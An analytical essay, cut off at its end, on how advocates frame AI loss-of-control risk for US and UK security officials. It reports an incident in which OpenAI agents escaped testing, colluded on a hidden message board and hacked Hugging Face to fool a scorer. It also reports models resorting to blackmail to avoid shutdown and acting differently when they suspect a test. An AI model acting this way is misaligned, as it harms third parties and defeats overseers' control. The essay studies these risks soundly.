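The paper's clearest example is a program that researchers trained to get through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still went to the right-hand end instead. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals produced the same behaviour on the original courses, so no test on those courses could have revealed the mistake.

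An AI system can learn to pursue the wrong goal without sabotage, malice or consciousness. CNAS calls this misalignment and distinguishes it from ordinary unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things gets better at hitting them as it becomes more capable. A misaligned system may also take many consistent steps in the wrong direction, whereas random errors often cancel out or attract attention. The fault may appear only when conditions change, as they constantly do in war, partly because the enemy is trying to change them.

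The coin example shows that a system can learn the wrong goal, but not that a frontier model would learn a dangerous one. When the paper appeared in March 2026, researchers had seen worse misalignment in experiments than in real use, and some new models behaved better than their predecessors.

The comparison with accidents suits the US Defense Department, which already accepts that the problem exists. Its AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who agrees can still want better tests. But the comparison does not hold for the most capable systems, because an advanced model might conceal its faults from engineers, unlike a faulty Patriot missile system.

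### Something like an insider

Security agencies also worry about insiders, meaning employees who misuse the access their job gives them. Agencies usually limit what each person can reach and watch for unusual behaviour. These precautions work whether the employee is spying, disgruntled or careless, so an agency can apply them to an AI system without deciding whether it has intentions.

In AI laboratories, models write training code, produce training data and help to evaluate their successors, which CNAS likens to trusted insider access. A misaligned model could pass its faults on to later, more capable models. Withers and his co-authors want agencies to hold exercises in which testers play the part of a model working against its operators. The testers would get the model's access, for example to email or computer code, and try to do harm without triggering the safeguards.

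The best-known evidence comes from a June 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers gave leading models access to staff emails at a simulated company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to shut the model down. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that a real workplace was unlikely to combine so many pressures to misbehave.

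A model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it will behave well in use, because it may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

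Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, which makes the danger greater than with human insiders, whose loyalties and weaknesses differ. CNAS therefore advises agencies to buy from at least two developers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the paper, so Sacks could count it as another product of what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". But its main recommendations are fairly ordinary procurement advice that makes sense for anyone who wants military AI to work.

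### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 advocates gained a real example. OpenAI had been testing agents on cyber security problems, some of them impossible to solve. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents escaped from their test environment and moved through several systems for about two months before anyone realised what they were doing. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible and that GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity three days later, connected it to the intrusion and admitted its role on 21 July.

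OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

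The first explanation for the agents' attack on Hugging Face was that they were trying to steal the answers to their test, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's investigators said instead that the agents had found ways to cheat and were trying to get an automated scoring system to accept the results. The agents divided up the work of learning how to fool it and attacked Hugging Face as part of that research, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

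This looks like a large-scale version of a fault that Withers and his co-authors had described in March. In an early experiment, human judges watched through a camera and rewarded a robotic arm for grasping an object. The arm learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Such training reinforces whatever earns a high score. The OpenAI agents apparently did not need to be hostile to people or want power to attack a company unrelated to their task.

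The agents' teamwork alarmed people more than their cheating did. Agents wrote about "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". One wrote "We should obey collective", stalled, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. These phrases matched what the agents did, though they do not show that the agents had feelings, because a language model can write about loyalty without feeling it. Hundreds of programs working together can attempt things that one program cannot.

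The harm was small. The intruders exposed a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, along with some passwords or keys for its internal messaging, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and exposed some of the company's internal data to the internet. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or services. Amodei, who cites the case as a main reason for slowing AI development, agrees that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

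The case is strong evidence, however, that developers can lose control of their systems. Hundreds of agents attacked a real target that nobody had given them, and the developer did not stop them in time. OpenAI called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

The account of what drove the agents is less certain. OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and restricted it to the week of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the model's analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the model.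 METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have caught any.

Negligence explains why the agents could get out, but not why they attacked someone once they had. Some people still blame the company more than the technology. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the possibility that the year's AI hacks came from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", and OpenAI was certainly slow to notice. But the problem wasn't confined to OpenAI. By May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several leading developers acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done.

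Whether the intruder was a person or a program made little immediate difference to the people defending Hugging Face's servers, who had to find it, shut it out and repair the damage either way. The distinction matters more for prevention. A government can threaten a hostile state with retaliation and a criminal with prison, but it cannot deter a program that way. It has to act on the companies that build and run such systems, and members of Congress soon proposed bills to do so.

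### What security practitioners think

Security practitioners were taking loss of control seriously before they knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

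Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, typically for ten years. More than 93 per cent had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, but only 16 per cent listed cyber security as an area of expertise. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey as a partner. The researchers acknowledge that they may have reached too many people who think AI is an important issue.

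The respondents worried most about misuse. Some 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national security, while 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. But 87 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The wording may explain part of that spread, because "outside human control" could describe anything from the Hugging Face agents to a permanent takeover.

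The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 61 per cent "rate the catastrophe risk at or above the level they themselves deem acceptable".

| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | Share | Approximate number |
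|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Fewer than half of this group clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit. In the survey's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, attribute the "at or above" view to a majority of respondents, but the 34 people who held it made up about 31 per cent of everyone surveyed. The result also covers catastrophes of every kind, including a terrorist's use of AI, so it does not measure concern about losing control.

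Most respondents saw a real chance that AI would escape human control within a decade, but a majority put the chance that it would cause extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. This combination of answers was less publicised but is more relevant to the "doomer" label, because people with long government careers can evidently take loss of control seriously without believing that AI will cause extinction. Some respondents thought a true loss of control improbable, or argued that people could still manage systems that have no will of their own. When asked whether operators could detect and correct an agent that exceeded its limits, 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how the operators had set up the system, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible.

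### From one intrusion to the whole internet

A break-in that does little damage is far from a national disaster. Amodei made the boldest attempt to connect the two when he forecast that a swarm might be able to take over the internet 6 to 12 months from September 2026, or between March and September 2027. This swarm would be as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable, and would work through a "botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

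The forecast covers only what a swarm could do, which makes it harder to refute than its dates suggest. If September 2027 passes without incident, Amodei can say that developers were careful or lucky. Testers could check part of the forecast by releasing groups of agents into many separate simulated networks and seeing how far they spread.

Capabilities are growing fast enough to make the question reasonable. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models can handle would grow 2.4-fold in 6 months and 5.9-fold in 12, and the newest models have improved faster than that. But the OpenAI agents reached dozens of servers at one company, and the internet has billions of devices. Handling tasks a few times longer would not by itself be enough to get from dozens of machines to billions.

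*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports objections that security specialists quickly raised. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown how it would get from concept to reality. Sabin adds that the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters off, so they were not typical of products in everyday use.

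Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the most useful objection: a swarm of AI agents comes with "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on other people's hijacked devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs a powerful model and a lot of computing power. If it uses a company's model, the company can notice and cut it off. If it uses an open model, somebody has to pay for the computers.

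OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point over two months but did not, because it did not know what they were doing. A swarm large enough to threaten the internet would use far more computing power and should be easier to spot. The developer could lose the ability to stop a model if it copied itself to outside computers. CNAS thought this unrealistic as recently as 2025 but expects it to become more pressing as models get better at hacking. Most household devices are too weak to run a frontier model, so the swarm would have to seize data centres and keep their owners from switching them off.

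Amodei's damage estimate is easier to defend than his picture of a takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do "many billions" of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Doppel may benefit from such fears, and "many billions" could be a tenth of Amodei's figure or less. But an attack on a few suppliers is much easier to imagine than the capture of the entire internet.

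An invented example shows how much the expected loss depends on the chance that an escape causes extreme damage. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that models become capable enough within a year, a 50 per cent chance that they are still as misaligned as OpenAI's agents were, and a 25 per cent chance that a swarm then escapes and nobody stops it in time. The chance of a serious escape would be 10 per cent. The expected loss would be $3 billion if one such escape in ten did $300 billion of damage, but $30 million if only one in a thousand did. Nobody has the data to choose between those figures. The Hugging Face case provides evidence about escape and misalignment, but very little about the size of the worst outcome.

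Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is far more pessimistic than the sceptics. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she was not sure there would be another warning in time. Her alarm deserves attention because she studied the agents' behaviour closely, but the percentage is only an impression.

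Other critics question Amodei's position more than his forecast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and someone who fully accepts the forecast could share that objection.

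In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. Security officials usually think about accidents and intrusions in the same way, as dangers that precautions can reduce.

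That month also showed how easily people can mistake ordinary failures for rogue AI. After disruptions at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence. Mullin also said he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the FAA's trouble came from installing a router, that JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and that Microsoft had run short of network capacity.

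## How do advocates present the risk to policymakers?

Advocates who want officials to act on AI and want to escape the "doomer" label tend to talk about security instead of safety and to send speakers with military or intelligence experience. They present precautions as a source of national strength, admit what they don't know and ask for a specific measure. The evidence for these tactics is mostly the experience of people who have tried them, and each tactic has a drawback.

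### From "safety" to "security"

The most visible change in vocabulary came from governments rather than advocates. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

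Kyle nevertheless promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They were largely right, because the institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. Ten days later, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told MPs that the new name "better reflects" the team's remit and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He also warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained a concern after the renaming. By mid-2026 the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The institute now describes its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

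The institute lost some goodwill among groups that put present harms first when it changed its name. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, saw a pivot away from "safety" towards "national security". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objects to the defence partnership, arguing that AI systems used in military and intelligence work create security risks of their own because attackers can exploit their flaws.

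The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not listed, though "such as" leaves room for it. CAISI would also compare American AI with that of rival countries and search foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system). It would also represent the United States against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, a role that fits poorly with testing whether that technology is dangerous.

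Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Testing did continue, and in 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart together assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. But CAISI's instructions now include promoting the industry whose products it tests, which supports Carvao's view. An advocacy group that hopes to work with the Commerce Department also has a reason to describe its decisions favourably.

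An official who dislikes a rule can dismiss even a security argument for it as a pretext, much as others dismiss safety arguments as doomerism. In his announcement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

### Who delivers the message

Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone report and helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, is now president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In June 2025 he testified at a hearing transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Beall recalled that in 2018, in his Pentagon office, he watched a speech by Xi Jinping and noticed a book about machine learning on Xi's shelf.

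Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another, which he called "humanity against time", to avoid losing control of superintelligence. He said such systems could destroy electric grids, create incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world, but he also said the country could not afford to be "techno-optimist or doomers". No test supports claims on this scale, and critics might have called them doomerism if they had come from a campaigner with no Pentagon career. The politicians did not need much persuading. Before Beall spoke, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate an AI army that had escaped human control.

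Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, approved of Beall's performance, especially a late exchange about AI that could leave people "not just unemployed, but unemployable". A former Pentagon official can therefore give a committee on China a frightening warning and still satisfy people who are more worried about AI than most.

In April 2026 a lawmaker raised the question of extinction at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", held soon after Anthropic had announced Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* reports that Robert Atkinson, founder of a think tank on technology policy, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government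 to fund serious research on AI safety. Beall gave a less dramatic warning, that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected key national security concerns.

Advocates tone down their language for listeners like Crane, yet he raised the possibility they usually leave out. His question is evidence that some conservatives with military backgrounds will discuss it, though it does not show what Crane would vote for. The other members worried about many different things, including pornographic fakes, energy use and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI model might judge lethal action immoral and stop American forces from taking it. That is also a security concern, but it could lead Congress to demand fewer restraints on military AI.

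Speakers with security careers also bring their own priorities. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman, appeared with Jack Clark of Anthropic at a May 2025 public meeting, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Hurd's first concern was whether the intelligence agencies were using AI enough. He thought the most immediate danger was autonomous warfare, citing a $20,000 drone that can destroy a $6 million radar. An advocate who recruits a speaker like Hurd gains credibility, but the speaker may mostly argue for faster military adoption.

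Advocates' other common choice of messenger is a pair from opposing parties, as with Ball and Buchanan's article in the New York Times. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the government restrict dangerous AI systems. A year earlier, Moran had attended the hearing where Beall testified. Beall's AI Policy Network backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. A joint proposal is harder to call partisan, but it can be limited to what both parties will accept.

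### Risk management as national strength

Many American officials regard safety rules as a handicap in the contest with China, so advocates often present precautions as part of winning it. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the same committee as Beall that winning the race to build powerful AI was "necessary but not sufficient", because America also had to get safety right. Beall called his programme "protect, promote, and prepare". The government would protect American technology by stopping China from obtaining it, including smuggled chips, and would promote AI by building and selling more of it, partly through deregulation. Only the "prepare" part dealt with loss of control.

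The Center for a New American Security made the most careful version of this argument in its November 2025 report on preparing for AI risks. Egan and colleagues called risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", because it sustains public trust and prevents setbacks. They wrote that the United States should not adopt policies "built solely on speculative fears", and quoted President Trump saying that AI brought "peril as well as … progress" and that he wanted smart rules. A Republican can therefore accept the whole argument without admitting that the administration was wrong.

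Egan and colleagues admit that most early proposals to regulate AI have to rely on projections, because the technology changes faster than policy does. They propose preparing measures before they are needed. For instance, the White House science office would draw up a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing, for use if voluntary arrangements with the companies failed. An interagency group would also plan for particular AI emergencies. This preparation wastes little effort if the danger never appears, and it doesn't require officials to agree now on how likely disaster is.

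The weakness of the approach is that it makes safety a means to national leadership. An official who has accepted the argument has a good reason to drop any precaution that would slow American companies and let a rival catch up. Supporters can also take only the parts they like. Beall asked for "deregulation and acceleration" along with his safety measures, and an accelerationist could vote for the former and ignore the safety measures.

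Appeals to national strength can also make domestic dangers look smaller. After describing the experiment in which Claude attempted blackmail, Clark told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." Thirteen months later, an American company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took days to realise it was responsible.

### Admitting uncertainty

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published on 26 January 2026, Amodei recommends avoiding doomerism when discussing AI risk, acknowledging uncertainty and intervening "as surgically as possible". He blames the backlash against AI safety partly on people who became prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He wants a discussion that is "sober, fact-based, and well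 equipped to survive changing tides".

Amodei also disagrees with the pessimists about what the evidence shows. They usually argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many tasks will learn to seek power and eventually use it against people. He objects that they treat a plausible story as proof, and that real models have turned out to be much stranger and less focused on a single goal than they assume. He still thinks some models could develop destructive aims, because their makers cannot fully predict or control what training produces. He concludes that governments should pass limited rules now, while researchers find out whether stronger ones are justified.

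Amodei does not always follow his own advice. His essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and the heading of its first section on risk is a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He writes that he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", but he also sees a "very strong chance" of powerful AI within a few years. He asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagines a national security official calling it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". Because the country is invented, the passage sounds as authoritative as a security assessment but lacks the evidence a real one would need.

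Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, complained that the essay narrows the range of possible action and attacks "anyone who speaks too plainly". If the pessimists are right, calling their view "quasi-religious" makes officials less likely to listen to them when it matters most. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's proposed remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

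Security audiences have good reason to want caution because they remember earlier alarms. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spoke alongside Clark and Hurd, recalled that early fears about basement hackers and terrorists attacking through computers proved "overstated", but said AI might now make them come true. His argument is persuasive because he admits the earlier mistake and explains what could be different now.

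Clark was less careful at the same meeting. He said there was "credible information" that AI could help experts do harm with biology and teach non-experts to do dangerous things. The laboratory trial published nine months later found no clear benefit for beginners. The trial did not prove Clark wrong, but a listener who remembered his confidence might trust his next warning less. Clark also told Congress that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could be "buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". That description is vague enough that people could disagree about whether the forecast came true, which makes it a poor basis for policy.

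Senator Mark Kelly offers a simple model for presenting the risk. At a March 2026 event, transcribed in Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), he cited estimates that AI could leave 12 million Americans unemployed by about 2030, but immediately added that higher productivity had created jobs in the past and that anyone who claimed to know the outcome was probably lying. He still wanted the government to prepare. On security, he asked for a narrow law directing the National Security Agency to advise on protecting American AI systems from foreign spies.

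Politicians sometimes leave out caveats when they discuss safety research. When Krishnamoorthi questioned Clark, he brought up an Anthropic experiment in which a model could let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Clark explained that researchers put models into extreme situations to study their safety. "So the answer is yes," Krishnamoorthi said, and Clark agreed. Viewers would have heard that an AI chose to kill someone, but might have missed that the victim and the situation were invented. Advocates therefore need to state the main limitation in the same sentence as the finding, where it is harder to remove.

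### Asking for something an official can do

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with staff of members of Congress, that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Akash talked about "global security risks from advanced AI" and expected staffers to laugh at the idea of extinction. Few did, and some were already worried about it. But congressional staff hear about far more problems than they can work on, and many were glad that somebody else was dealing with this one and did not expect their own office to take it up.

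Many of the staffers asked whether Akash had draft legislation, but he had none. Only about a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing an AI bill or helping with one. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding such people, and wished he had brought a bill, a one-page summary and business cards. He warned that staffers are polite to everyone, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence of success. A more cynical reader, who had worked on AI policy in Washington since 2018, claimed in the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

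When Akash used security vocabulary with staffers, he included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers and rarely stressed them. He later wrote that he would emphasise them more if he did it again, and in a subsequent comment he said that people had become more willing to discuss them. The staffers had been more open-minded than he assumed, so he may have softened the message to avoid an objection that most of them did not have.

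Other groups also learned to bring legislative proposals. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* features Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, who met more than 50 staffers while their organisation drafted a model bill. Even campaigners who speak openly of extinction now make specific requests. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), volunteers at a gathering of PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, asked congressional offices to support a treaty with China and a specific bill on evaluating AI. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea writes that the group, whose briefings lead with extinction, has persuaded more than 110 British lawmakers to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat.

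The printed material that volunteers carry can mix the two styles awkwardly. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* provides a four-page handout whose proposals rely on the government's existing national security powers. Its companion, *Cheat Sheet*, sensibly advises volunteers to build a relationship instead of making a pitch and leaving. But one of its "key stats to drop" is a 10 to 25 per cent chance of "civilizational catastrophe", which it attributes to Amodei. A staffer can neither check that number nor act on it, whereas a proposal based on an existing power at least gives the office a place to start.

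The most useful requests are ones the official has the power to grant. A committee can fund tests or demand information, and an agency can set security standards for what it buys. In June 2025 Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control, which would fill a gap because CAISI's new remit covered only unclassified evaluations. The Lieu–Moran bill would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the records investigators need. The government could then respond in proportion, by slowing a model down, limiting access to it, suspending it or shutting it off.

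Small requests are easier to grant after a real incident. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. Nobody could have written a comparable letter about extinction, because there was no event to ask about. But if advocates always ask for small things, officials may grant the request and consider the matter closed. An incident-reporting rule, for example, would help investigators after the next attack but would not by itself prevent it.

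### A warning rewritten

Suppose an advocate who believes that "AI could kill us all" has a few minutes with the staff of a congressional committee. The sentence names no system, no evidence and no action. Using the December 2026 test results, the advocate could replace it with this:

> In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had taken over a well-protected imitation of a company network in all 23 attempts. A senior official at Britain's cyber-defence agency expects models that anyone can download to match the older of the two during 2027, and many organisations take years to replace vulnerable systems. The test network had no security team, and a faulty setting gave the models a head start, so we don't know how they would do against a defended company. We ask the committee to fund a CAISI test with defenders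 present and require a report on the results within six months.

The paragraph answers a staffer's likely questions: what happened, who found it, when, why it matters now, how sure anyone is and what the office should do. A sceptic can look up the test and dispute the forecast about downloadable models without taking a view on superintelligence. The new test would also let the committee find out, at modest cost, whether ordinary defenders can easily stop the models.

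However, the rewritten version warns of damage to companies, whereas the speaker feared that everyone would die. The speaker may also have feared that AI would act on its own, but the models in the British test attacked a network because the testers told them to. An advocate could restore part of that concern by adding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had given them that target. That still would not show that a future system could permanently escape human control.

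Rewriting the warning also narrows the remedy. Somebody who expects extinction would hardly be satisfied with another cyber test, and might want an international halt to AI development. Better network security would address almost all of the rewritten warning but very little of the original. The staffer also no longer knows what the speaker really believes, and may feel misled on finding out later. The speaker can avoid that by adding, "I also worry that much more capable systems could threaten everyone's lives, but this test does not show that."

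## Should advocates talk about human extinction anyway?

Advocates who fear human extinction can probably say so to legislators without alienating most of them, especially if they also present evidence and make a specific request. Talking about extinction seems to be a poor way to get the general public to act. Both conclusions are tentative because campaigners produced most of the evidence, and little of it compares how similar people respond to blunt and softer warnings.

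### The case for candour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people advise those who share that view to talk about lost jobs or AI-assisted terrorists instead of extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares calls that approach "too clever by half".

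Soares's strongest reason for talking about extinction is that rules against deepfakes, or even against AI-assisted bioterrorism, would not stop a company from building superintelligence, so an advocate could win all of them without reducing the main danger. He also thinks that when people argue for causes they privately consider secondary, their arguments don't quite make sense, and listeners notice and stop trusting them. He adds that there may not be time for a campaign that starts with familiar problems and works up to superintelligence over many years.

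The argument about remedies applies to the security case too, but Soares concedes that the measures overlap somewhat. Government testers and auditors inside AI companies, for example, would be useful whether the danger is a hacking tool or a system that escapes control. The argument about trust applies only to people who hide what they believe. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns about hacking because defending networks is his job, and as far as anyone knows, he isn't hiding a more alarming opinion.

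Soares thinks that people who fear extinction help create the stigma they complain about. In MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and treat the idea as shameful. He says they take it more seriously when the speaker presents it as an obvious danger that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories also recognise. By courage he means stating the danger plainly, and he accepts that an arrogant or overconfident manner can cause a backlash.

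Soares describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought the process could start in as little as three years. This anecdote is weak evidence, and Soares reports the objection that politicians may just say what they think their supporters want to hear. But Akash had a similar impression after 50 to 70 meetings in Congress, where staffers seemed more open to the subject than expected.

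SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Newsom vetoed, is harder to interpret. According to Soares, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Friends of his helped draft it, and he advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. One of the drafters concluded that it was still slightly too controversial, and might have survived if they had weakened it a little more.

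Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz attacked AI regulation for helping China, while J.D. Vance attacked it for protecting big technology companies from competition. He concluded that politicians saw an ordinary dispute about an ordinary industry and had not grasped the warning. He also thinks that a law about annual reports looks suspicious coming from people who expect everyone to die. He admits that the episode fits both interpretations. A blunter bill might have made legislators take the danger seriously, or it might have failed sooner.

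The book's early readers provide somewhat better evidence. Soares thinks he and Yudkowsky asked only seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a former White House security adviser, found it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that the issue demanded attention. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction but still wanted precautions against the worst outcomes.

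Blunt language did not put these readers off, and Shanahan engaged with the argument without accepting it. But seven people are a very small sample, and the security figures Soares quotes had all left their government posts. Several members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote. Politicians who face elections may have seen a risk that retired officials did not. The SB 1047 drafter was surprised by the endorsements too, but pointed out that success in 2025 does not show that candour would have worked in 2023.

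### ControlAI's briefings

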